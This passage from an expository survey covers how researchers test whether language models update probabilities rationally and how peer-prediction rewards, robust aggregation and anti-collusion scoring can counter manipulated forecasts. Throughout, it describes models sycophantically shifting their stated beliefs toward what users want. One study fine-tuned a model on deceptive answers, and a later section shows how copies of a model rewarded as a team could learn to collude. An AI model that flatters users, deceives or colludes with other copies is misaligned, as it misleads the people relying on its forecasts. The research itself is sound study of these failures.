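Economists have another test that uses the size of the changes as well as their direction. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) starts from the idea that a rational person who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up more certain. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

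For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If a probability goes from *p* to *p′*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

Under the martingale property *p′* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero, however much or little information arrives.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will be heads:

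| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. That equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, all of which has gone by the end.

Now suppose the importer complains, and the model lowers its probability from 80% to 55%. The importer apologizes, and the model goes back to 80%. The two changes add up to a movement of 0.125, all of it excess, because the model ends exactly as uncertain as it started. This excess would not show up in a comparison of only the first and last probabilities.

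One conversation is rarely enough to show that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational one will sometimes receive a run of conflicting evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, total movement exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time. Passing that limit would take 44 swings of 25 points. Testers therefore pool many conversations and check whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to pool enough data for the combined movement to reach at least 3, which would take 24 conversations like the importer's.

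People don't pass this test perfectly either. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty once they had removed very rapid fluctuations.

Pooling can hide opposite errors because they cancel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A model that lowers its probability too much after a grumble and too little after a strike notice could have average excess movement of zero. The paper addresses this by testing whether excess movement varies with the strength of the evidence. For a chatbot, that would mean analysing conversations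 that contain only pressure separately from those that contain evidence.

### Both tests on models that run experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model searched for the best combination of ingredients or components, for instance for a chemical reaction. It chose a batch of combinations to try, received the measured results and chose the next batch. Another model read this reasoning and estimated the probability the first model assigned to each option being in the best combination.

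All five models overreacted to new results. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score negative at every step, whether the prompt used real chemical names or disguised the task completely. The first results moved the models' probabilities about three times as much as later ones did. Probabilities inferred from the models' choices, without their reasoning, showed the same pattern.

This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Their models mostly reasoned about information they already had, while these models kept receiving new data. A model may become less likely to change its view when it reasons without new information, and still give too much weight to the next thing it reads. A chatbot in conversation is closer to the second situation, although what it reads may be a user's opinion rather than a laboratory measurement.

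Akke and colleagues also found that noisy measurements can make a rational forecaster appear to overreact. Suppose a model's probability stays at 70%, but the tester's readings are 75%, then 68%, then 71%. The readings move although the probability doesn't, and after a reading that is too high, the next is usually lower. In a simulation, noise gave a perfectly rational forecaster a Martingale Score of −0.035 and an excess movement of 0.024 per step. After correction, both were close to zero. Simple noise like this lowers the score, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues reported.

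The correction for excess movement could hide the effect of pressure. It estimates noise from how strongly consecutive changes go in opposite directions, but pressure can also produce such reversals, as when a model drops to 55% after a user complains and returns to 80% after an apology. The correction would subtract that reversal as noise. A tester could instead estimate the noise by replaying the same conversation several times and measuring how much the stated probability varies.

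### Do the updates make forecasts better?

A calibrated forecaster's uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), equals its expected Brier score. When real information moves its probabilities, its Brier score should therefore improve, on average, by the amount of the movement. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found that additional information often made models' forecasts worse.

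In one experiment, researchers gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as blood glucose, and estimated the probability each model assigned to diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and estimated the probability again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first.

Pal and colleagues also compared the model's second probability with the one implied by its other estimates, as BASIL did. The typical gap was about 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probabilities all came from the tokens "T" and "F", because the models often refused to state a number for a medical question. Stated probabilities might behave differently.

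A second experiment tested whether models bet according to their beliefs. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of future events, showed them the market's probabilities, and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 80% should bet against it, even though it thinks the event is likely. Most models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, but on real questions no model chose the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time. In many cases, the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time.

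Some of those bets may have been reasonable, because a market price is evidence and could have changed the model's estimate. But the profit of the trader at the start of this section measures how inconsistent a model's stated probabilities are, and these results suggest that a real model might not trade at those probabilities.

In a third experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and recorded how often the models kept those answers. A consistent model should keep its answers more often when it is more confident. The researchers scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the model did so at every step up in confidence. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. With confidence taken from token probabilities, Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it tended to abandon answers more often when it was more confident. Its score on those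 questions was 0.64 when the researchers instead measured confidence by how often it repeated the same answer.

The score depends only on the order in which a model gives up its answers. A model that abandons 90% of its most confident answers and 95% of its least confident ones could still score +1. An instruction to hold on to confident beliefs and be flexible about others raised Llama's average from 0.59 to 0.75 on the repeated-answer measure, but the higher score doesn't show that Llama gave up the right number of answers.

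### Training away the drift

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' probabilities steadier. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with each new answer written after the previous ones. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its probability of choosing each option should stay the same on average. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled.

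Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. In one, they first asked the question in separate sessions and put those answers, called seed answers, in the prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with a self-consistency loss, which trains the model's earlier probabilities to match the average of its later ones without using the correct answer.

A steadier model was not always better calibrated. On the common-sense questions, five seed answers reduced Llama's drift and raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, matching the accuracy of a single ordinary answer. But its calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Adding fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.07, compared with 0.11 for a single ordinary answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but doesn't guarantee calibration.

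Nobody disputed the models' answers in this study, and training with the same loss on conversations where users push back could backfire. If a model says 80% and then predictably falls to 60% under pressure, it can satisfy the martingale property by staying at 80% or by saying 60% from the start. A loss that treats the later probability as the target would train the model to say 60% from the start, which builds the effect of the pressure into its first answer.

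### When flattery averages out

Suppose a model assigns 50% to each claim in a set, and half of the claims are true. It then moves to 80% if the user wants the claim to be true and to 20% if the user wants it to be false. The users have no evidence, and their wishes are evenly split. The average probability stays at 50%, as the martingale property requires. Each change produces a movement of 0.09 and reduces uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16, so there is no excess movement. If the model also follows evenly split wishes on other questions, moving 15 points up or down from 40% or 60%, the Martingale Score is zero too.

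A tester who knew what each user wanted could separate the two groups and see that the model's probability rose with one and fell with the other. This alone doesn't prove flattery, because well-informed users could have the same effect. Similarly, a trader who knows that a strike notice will arrive tomorrow can profit by betting against a perfectly rational forecaster who doesn't know.

The outcomes show that only half of the claims the model now rates at 80% are true, so its average Brier score has worsened from 0.25 to 0.34. Augenblick and Rabin suggest adding the outcome to the end of each series of probabilities, as a final move to 0% or 100%. In this example, the square of the final move averages 0.34, but only 0.16 of uncertainty remained, so 0.18 of the movement is excess.

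Another outcome-based test is to regress the forecast's error (outcome minus forecast) on its latest revision. In the example, claims that the model raised by 30 points turn out to be true 30 points less often than it says, and claims it lowered by 30 points turn out to be true 30 points more often. The slope is −1, which means the entire revision was a mistake. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) applied this kind of regression to a language model's forecasts of artificial number series. The slope was negative under all six conditions, so the model overreacted to recent values there too.

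Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with whether its answers were correct, and found worse calibration after a persuasive message. In 24% of the conversations where Llama-3.1-8B's token-based confidence increased, the model had just replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

A model that never changes its probability is harder to catch because it shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, and its Martingale Score is zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who ignores evidence can pass their test. Comparing the probabilities with outcomes doesn't expose the model either if 80% of all the claims it rates at 80% come true. The tester has to group the claims by what the user provided. Only about 67% of the shipments that the model still rates at 80% after the importer has forwarded a strike notice will clear on time.

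## Rewarding honest reports when the true answer is unknown

Developers can use outcomes to detect flattery that they would miss by looking only at the model's own numbers, but they often have no outcomes to use. A forecast for 2035 can't be checked in time to guide training now, and people may never settle whether a contract clause is fair. Peer prediction works without outcomes by scoring each participant's report against the reports of others.

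### Scoring one report against another

Paying people for agreeing with each other discourages anyone with an unusual experience from reporting it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) presents a scheme that avoids this problem.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of customers a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45% a good experience. If a customer has a bad experience, low quality becomes more likely, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the scheme paid customers for agreeing with the next customer's report, the unhappy customer would do better by claiming to be happy.

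In peer prediction, the customer reports only "good" or "bad". The operator uses Bayes' rule to turn that report into a forecast of what another customer will say, then grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule. An honest "bad" becomes a 54% forecast that the other customer will say "good", and a false "good" becomes a 71% forecast. The true probability is 54%, so the honest report scores higher on average (−0.69 versus −0.75 under the logarithmic rule).

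Honesty is the best choice only if the other customer is honest too. This makes honest reporting a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but it isn't the only one. If every customer says "good" regardless of experience, each earns −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Miller and colleagues suggest having participants fund each other's payments, so the total is fixed and they can't all gain by colluding. GRPO has a similar effect when it subtracts the group's average reward.

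Participants may also have outside reasons to misreport, such as a friendship with the owner of the restaurant they are reviewing. The operator can multiply all the payments until the reward for honesty exceeds the outside gain. A developer who also rewards a model for pleasing users could similarly give the peer-prediction reward more weight, but would need to know how much the model gains from flattery.

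The scheme has two demanding requirements. The operator must know how common good products are and how often each kind satisfies customers. Past ratings can help estimate both. Participants must also have no other information that helps predict the report they are scored against. Miller and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with an earlier economic model of "yes-men". An employee has an opinion about a plan and some idea of what the boss will think. If the operator scores the employee against the boss's report, no scoring rule can extract the employee's opinion alone, and the employee will partly say what they expect the boss to say.

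### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec removed the first requirement in 2004 with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The answer then earns an information score:

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of respondents who gave this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

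The average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* predictions. If 80% of a group say "true" and everyone predicted that 70% would, "true" earns ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.13 and "false" earns ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.41.

The prediction earns a second score, which is highest when it matches the actual shares. If $x_k$ is the share who gave answer *k* and $y_k$ is the share the respondent predicted, the prediction score is

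$$\sum_k x_k \ln\frac{y_k}{x_k}$$

In the example, everyone loses 0.03 for predicting 70% instead of 80%. The total is 0.11 for each person who said "true" and −0.43 for each who said "false". Since four times as many people said "true", the rewards sum to zero across the group.

The method works because people reasonably treat their own experience as a clue to other people's. In the product example, customers who had a bad experience expect 46% of the others to have had one, while customers who had a good experience expect only 29%. An unhappy customer therefore expects "bad" to be more common than the group predicts, and "good" less common. In a large group, that customer's expected information score is 0.15 for honestly saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". The operator doesn't need to know the underlying probabilities because the method uses the respondents' predictions instead.

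A minority answer can also score higher than a majority one. If 20% of respondents say "false" when everyone predicted 10%, "false" scores 0.69 and "true" scores −0.12. This makes the method attractive for countering sycophancy, because the popular answer may be the one the user wanted.

### Sixty-four answers from one model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, turned the Bayesian Truth Serum into a training reward. They treat 64 responses from one model to the same prompt as the survey respondents. The prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion, and each response includes reasoning, an answer and a predicted percentage of "true" answers. A program calculates the rewards from the 64 responses alone, without needing the correct answer, and GRPO then makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

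Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each response starts with a private opinion drawn from the model's underlying belief, but that with some fixed probability it repeats the user's view instead. They prove three theorems under these assumptions. First, whatever answer a response gives, its average score is highest when it honestly predicts the group's answers. Second, in a large enough group, repeating the user's view scores lower on average than answering honestly, even if some other responses also repeat it. Third, switching all the responses from honest answering to another rule can't raise their average information score.

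The theorems compare average rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues note that they don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy. The second theorem can fail on individual questions. Suppose the responses all predict a nearly even split, but the model favours the user's view 90% of the time. Always following the user then earns 0.59, while answering honestly earns 0.37. This does little harm, because the model mostly agreed with the user anyway. If it favoured the user's view only 10% of the time, following the user would earn −1.61.

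The main experiment trained SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions. Mytsyk and colleagues asked the model 100 test questions with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23% of answers before training and 4% after. Training raised accuracy with the opinion present from 80% to 93% and lowered accuracy without it by 2 points. This was a single training run, and with only 100 test questions, the 13-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points.

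The benefit was less clear in four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On the same test, three of them changed their answers slightly more often after training, by 1 to 3 percentage points. Phi-3 changed its answers 9 points less often, but only because the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version saved before it began giving the same answer with and without the opinion. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve, as it changed only 10% of its answers before training. In conversations with five turns of pushback, all five models held their positions longer, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. However, a model that never varied its answer would do well in two of the three kinds of conversation.

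Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three methods that train on correct answers. Two of them did about as well on this test as the Bayesian Truth Serum, under which 4% of answers still changed, and used roughly one-eightieth of the compute. Wei and colleagues' synthetic-data method reduced the share of answers that changed to 1% and raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points. Pinpoint tuning, which adjusts only the attention heads most responsible for sycophancy, reduced it to 3% but made the model less accurate under a different prompt. With the third method, SMART, 17% still changed. Peer prediction is therefore most useful where correct answers are scarce, but that is also where developers will find it hardest to check whether the training worked.

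### Which part of the reward did the work?

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B with parts of the reward and with other peer-prediction methods. The table shows changes in percentage points, measured with a prompt that asked only for an answer:

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
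| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correctness | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |
| Randomized version of the robust method | 0 | −5 |

The information score failed on its own because nothing kept the predictions accurate. The model began giving the same answer to every question, and its accuracy on the validation questions fell to about 50%. This also cut the share of changed answers almost to zero with the prompt used in training, so a low share is reassuring only if accuracy doesn't fall.

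The success of the prediction score on its own is puzzling, because the score doesn't depend on the response's own answer, and in the theory honest and sycophantic responses earn the same score. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The prompt described a reward for answers that were more common than expected, and that description alone may have discouraged the model from agreeing with the user. Responses that give the majority answer may also predict the majority's size more accurately. Until someone separates these effects, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the mechanism in the theorems.

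Peer Truth Serum requires an answer but no prediction. A response is rewarded only if it matches another response, and the reward is larger if that answer has been rare in the model's earlier responses to the question. If 80% of those responses were "true", the reward might be 1.25 for a match on "true" and 5 for a match on "false". Without other information, the expected reward is 1 for either answer, so choosing the popular answer gives no advantage.

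The robust version of the Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of three or more, while the original needs a large group under similar assumptions. Yet the robust version made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward reduces sycophancy only if it is higher for rarer answers, as it is in the original method and Peer Truth Serum but not in the two robust versions. But the robust versions also score each response against only two others, which makes their rewards much noisier, and that noise alone could explain why they failed.

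### A small model that scores larger ones

The Bayesian Truth Serum compares short answers that a program can count. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to longer texts written by several models. They call one model the source and another the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

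$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 2% to 6%, the source scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The models take turns as source and target. The score is based on the idea that a model that understands a problem can help predict what other models will say about it, including their likely mistakes. If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. A second theorem shows that honesty remains approximately optimal when beliefs differ, if the group is large and varied.

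To test the method as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct grades of the answers.

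Peer prediction still worked when the models being scored were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it improved as the gap widened. By contrast, language models that graded answers directly did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones written by models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert can work out less of the answer alone, so it relies more on the source. A deceptive source therefore does more damage to the expert's prediction and receives a larger penalty.

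The pattern was not uniform in another test, though, where Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which expert and participants were paired. The highest figure came from pairing a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, although some much smaller experts did almost as well.

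Peer-prediction scores are also better for comparing models than for checking a single answer. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was at most 0.19, and it was −0.16 when the expert had 7 billion parameters. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, which may help explain the 0.19 but not the −0.16.

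The method can fail when too many participants are deceptive. In groups of four participants scored by a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones whenever they made up at least half of the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues told some models to deceive and others to be honest, whereas a user's message could push every participant in the same direction.

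### When every peer has read the same message

Survey respondents have different experiences, so their errors are partly independent, but the 64 responses in Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment come from the same model and prompt. The model can also use the user's opinion to predict its other responses, which puts it in the position of the yes-man.

The theory deals with this by assuming that pressure changes a response's answer but not its underlying opinion, and that it affects each response independently. SmolLM3-3B's reasoning often pointed to one answer before the response ended with the other, which gives the first assumption some support. But a user's insistence could also change the reasoning. Suppose 80% of a model's responses would call a claim true without the user's message, and the message persuades the model so that only 40% do. A "false" answer is then an honest report of the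 response's underlying opinion, and the reward does not bring the group back to 80%.

The same property could be an advantage when the message contains evidence. Unlike consistency training, the Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't penalize responses that change because of a strike notice, since a notice that changes the opinions behind them also changes which answers are honest. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test this, and their measure of sycophancy counts every changed answer as a fault, even a correction.

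Early in training, the reward can favour giving in to the user. Suppose 60% of responses would normally say "true", but half of all responses repeat the user's claim that the answer is "false". Then 30% say "true" and 70% say "false". If the model still predicts that 40% will say "false", that answer earns ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 and "true" earns −0.69. The reward keeps favouring "false" until the predictions account for the pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this, and sycophancy rose before it fell in four of their five runs with some form of this reward, though that could be due to chance.

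Their prompt may have contributed to the problem. They asked the model what percentage of people would answer "true", but the program compared this prediction with the model's own responses. People in general haven't read the user's message, so an accurate prediction about them would make the model's frequent capitulation look surprisingly common.

If all 64 responses give in and predict that all the others will too, each one earns zero, so GRPO can't move the model out of this state. The experiment without the prediction score and the one with Phi-3 both ended up there. A model that nearly always gives in would start close to this state, so the method may teach the most sycophantic models the least.

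The reward also can't distinguish honesty from systematic inversion. If the model reversed its honest answer in every response in the 80% example and adjusted its predictions to match, the labels would swap and the scores would stay the same. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce this inversion, because an ordinary assistant starts out mostly honest and any mixture of honest and inverted answers gets a lower reward than either does alone. That is plausible, but the result then depends on the model's initial behaviour, as in consistency training.

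Developers could reduce the shared error by using peers that have not seen the user's message. But scoring a model's response against those peers would also discourage the model from using any evidence in the message. Peers from different model families would avoid that problem, and Qiu and colleagues found that their method still worked with such a mixture. A mixture would help against sycophancy only if the models didn't all give in to the same user.

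### Extending the method to stated probabilities

Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents already give a percentage, but it is a forecast of how others will answer. Suppose a model would put a shipment's chance of clearing customs by Friday at 80%. If asked for a yes or no, it may say "yes" almost every time, so the best prediction of its other responses is close to 100%. An importer who took that figure as the chance of clearing customs by Friday would be much too confident.

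Developers could instead treat ranges of probability as the possible answers. Each response would include a range, such as 70–80%, and a prediction of how many other responses would give each range. But with ten ranges and 64 responses, each range would get only about six responses on average, so the scores would be noisy. The information score would also treat 10–20% and 60–70% as equally different from 70–80%.

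The original peer-prediction method is better suited to this. Miller and colleagues consider products that are either good or bad. They divide the probability that a product is good into equal ranges, and each rater reports only a range. They score the forecast implied by each report with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score. A rater then does best by choosing the range that contains their true belief, as long as the other raters are honest. If we replace "the product is good" with "the claim is true", each rater reports a rounded probability that the claim is true.

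To use this method, the operator must know how reports are distributed for true claims and for false ones, which developers could estimate from claims with known answers. The raters must also have independent information about the claim. Repeated responses from one model don't meet this condition, because they differ only through randomness in text generation. Different models might come closer to meeting it, as might copies of one model that read different documents. If one copy read the strike notice and another read the carrier's tracking records, a similar forecast from both would be real evidence about the shipment.

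*Collective Revelation* proposes a mechanism for human experts that is meant to reward honesty and allow for differences in how well informed they are, without requiring the true answer. It could suit a group of models with different information, but it would be less useful for 64 responses to one prompt, since they are all based on the same information.

A reward calculated only from reports can't guarantee calibration, even when peers are independent. If every participant gives 90% to each claim in a set, their rewards are the same whether 90% of the claims are true or only half are. Developers would need some claims with known outcomes so they could train the stated probability directly with a proper scoring rule. Before relying on peer scores for questions that nobody can settle, they could also use these claims to test whether the scores still favour accurate probabilities after a user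 objects.

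## Combining forecasts that someone may be trying to move

Peer prediction is designed to make every participant report honestly. An operator can instead accept that some reports will be dishonest, and combine all the reports in a way that limits how far the dishonest ones can move the result.

Suppose five models give a shipment a 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% chance of clearing customs by Friday. Someone then takes control of the models one at a time, starting with the highest forecast, and makes each report 1%. The table compares four ways of combining the five reports. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The log-odds mean averages the reports' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

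| Models corrupted | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| One | 62% | 75% | 75% | 52% |
| Two | 45% | 49% | 70% | 24% |
| Three | 30% | 24% | 1% | 9% |

The median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports as long as fewer than half of the reports are corrupt. Once corrupt reports are a majority, they can set it to any value. The trimmed mean fails earlier, as soon as there are more corrupt reports at one end than it drops from that end.

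A single report can move the mean of *n* probabilities by at most 100/*n* points, so the mean is fairly safe in a large group. The log-odds mean has no such limit, because log-odds fall without bound as a probability approaches zero. But it is less affected by a run that fails and returns 50% by default. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of five runs, four of which return 95%. One failed run lowers the mean by about 9 points and the log-odds mean by only about 4, since 50% has log-odds of zero. The best rule therefore depends on whether the operator expects failed runs or deliberate manipulation.

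A median can jump once more than half of its inputs have moved far in the same direction. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives an example, though its median is over data series and not over forecasters. The paper compared models' forecast errors before and after RLHF. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the errors grew more than tenfold on 41% of the series, but the median ratio of the error after RLHF to the error before was only 1.19. For a 405-billion-parameter model, they grew that much on 63% of the series, and the median ratio was 33.9.

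The median seems to be about as accurate as the mean when nobody is cheating. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that combines ten runs per question, gives Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median.

### Reporters who want a particular result

The median also removes one reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people report probabilities, and each wants the combined figure to be as close as possible to their own view. One thinks the probability is 70%, and the mean would be 80% if everyone were honest. That person can bring the mean down to 70% by reporting 20%.

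Forecasters can't pull the median toward their own belief by exaggerating. If the median is 80%, someone who believes 70% is already below it, so reporting 20% instead changes nothing. That person can move the median only by reporting more than 80%, which would push it further from 70%.

Moulin proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) that medians are essentially the only rules with this property. His theorem assumes that each person has one favourite outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. If a rule treats everyone alike, never picks an outcome that everybody would want to change, and never rewards a false report, then it takes the median of a set containing the reports and some fixed ballots. There must be fewer fixed ballots than people. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings,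 Laraki and colleagues, 2021) calls these ballots phantom voters.

An operator could use phantom voters to protect a forecast from interested parties. Suppose three people involved in the shipment report 20%, 30% and 90%, and the operator adds two phantom voters at 80%, the forecast a model made before receiving anything from those people. The median of the five numbers is 80%. It would fall below 80% only if all three people reported less than that.

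However, Moulin's voters report the outcome they want, which may not be what they believe. An importer who wants the lowest possible forecast, perhaps to justify a backup order, reports 0%, which is an honest statement of that preference. The median limits the importer's influence but doesn't reveal what the importer knows. It also limits the influence of a well-informed minority. If four forecasters say 80% and the fifth says 31% because a customs officer has warned of an inspection, the median stays at 80%.

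### Forecasters who share their winnings

Proper scoring rules reward each forecaster for honesty, but they assume that forecasters act alone. Suppose two forecasters believe 40% and 80%, and each earns 1 minus their Brier score. They compare notes and both report 60%:

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports: 40% and 80% | 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60 | 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20 |
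| Both report 60% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

They gain 0.08 in total whatever happens, and can divide it so that both are better off. Simon French pointed out this kind of collusion in 1985. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that on yes/no questions every strictly proper scoring rule allows it whenever the forecasters disagree. Under the Brier rule, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, so tripling the disagreement makes the gain nine times as large. The forecasters don't have to know about the scheme, because a website that collects their forecasts could submit the average and keep the difference.

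Chun and Shachter show that subtracting the group's average score from each payment still lets a coalition profit at the expense of any forecaster it leaves out.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting Probabilities*, proposed two partial remedies. The first prevents collusion if every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%, but the payments may have to become very large as that distance shrinks. The second pays forecasters partly according to the Brier score of the group's median report. It also prevents collusion, but forecasters may earn as much from some false reports as from truthful ones.

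Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a full solution. If there are *m* forecasters and every report is strictly between 0 and 1, a simple version of their scheme pays forecaster *i*

$$(m-1)^2\,(y-\bar p_{-i})^2-(y-p_i)^2$$

where *y* is the outcome, $p_i$ is the forecaster's own report and $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average of the others' reports. Forecasters can't change the first term by changing their own reports, so honesty is still each one's best choice. Suppose a third forecaster reports 50%. If the event happens, the two colluders earn 1.30 between them by reporting 40% and 80%, and also 1.30 by both reporting 60%. If it doesn't happen, they earn 1.70 either way. Their total depends only on the average of their reports, and changing that average loses them money under one of the two outcomes. To allow reports of exactly 0 or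 1, Neyman and Roughgarden add another term that depends on the others' average.

The scheme rules out only collusion that can't leave the forecasters worse off, whatever the outcome. They might still agree on false reports that each of them expects to gain from on average, a possibility Neyman and Roughgarden leave to further research. The scheme also rewards each forecaster more when the others are wrong, so it could give them a reason to mislead one another.

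Language models could learn to collude without any intention to cheat if developers rewarded a team for its total score. Suppose five copies of a model can exchange messages. Four forecast 80%, and the fifth, which has read an angry message from the importer, forecasts 10%. If all five report the average, 66%, their total reward rises by 0.39 whatever the outcome. But this also lowers the median from 80% to 66%, which removes the protection that the median offers. Developers can avoid this by rewarding each copy only for its own forecast and not letting the copies communicate.

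### Prizes for the best forecaster

Most forecasting competitions reward only the top scorers, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, and so expect an 80% chance of winning.

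Some real competitors think this way. Andrew Landgraf, whose model won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games, told the organizers that he had also modelled what his rivals would submit. He then chose the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without any randomness can always make honesty strictly best. Their remedy is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* wins with probability

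$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\right)$$

where $R_i$ can be 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score, and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the others' average on the same measure. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

The drawback is that no one's chance of winning among *n* forecasters can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. Honest reporting remains the best strategy if forecasters also believe that the events are independent.

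Developers can create the same problem when they train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. Suppose one version gives each claim its true probability of 80%, and another always says 100%. On five independent claims, the exaggerating version gets the better Brier score only if all five are true, which happens 33% of the time. On 20 claims, it gets the better score 7% of the time. A large set of independent test questions therefore removes most of the problem without a lottery. Questions that all depend on one event, such as a port strike, would not help as much.

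### Do manipulators get corrected?

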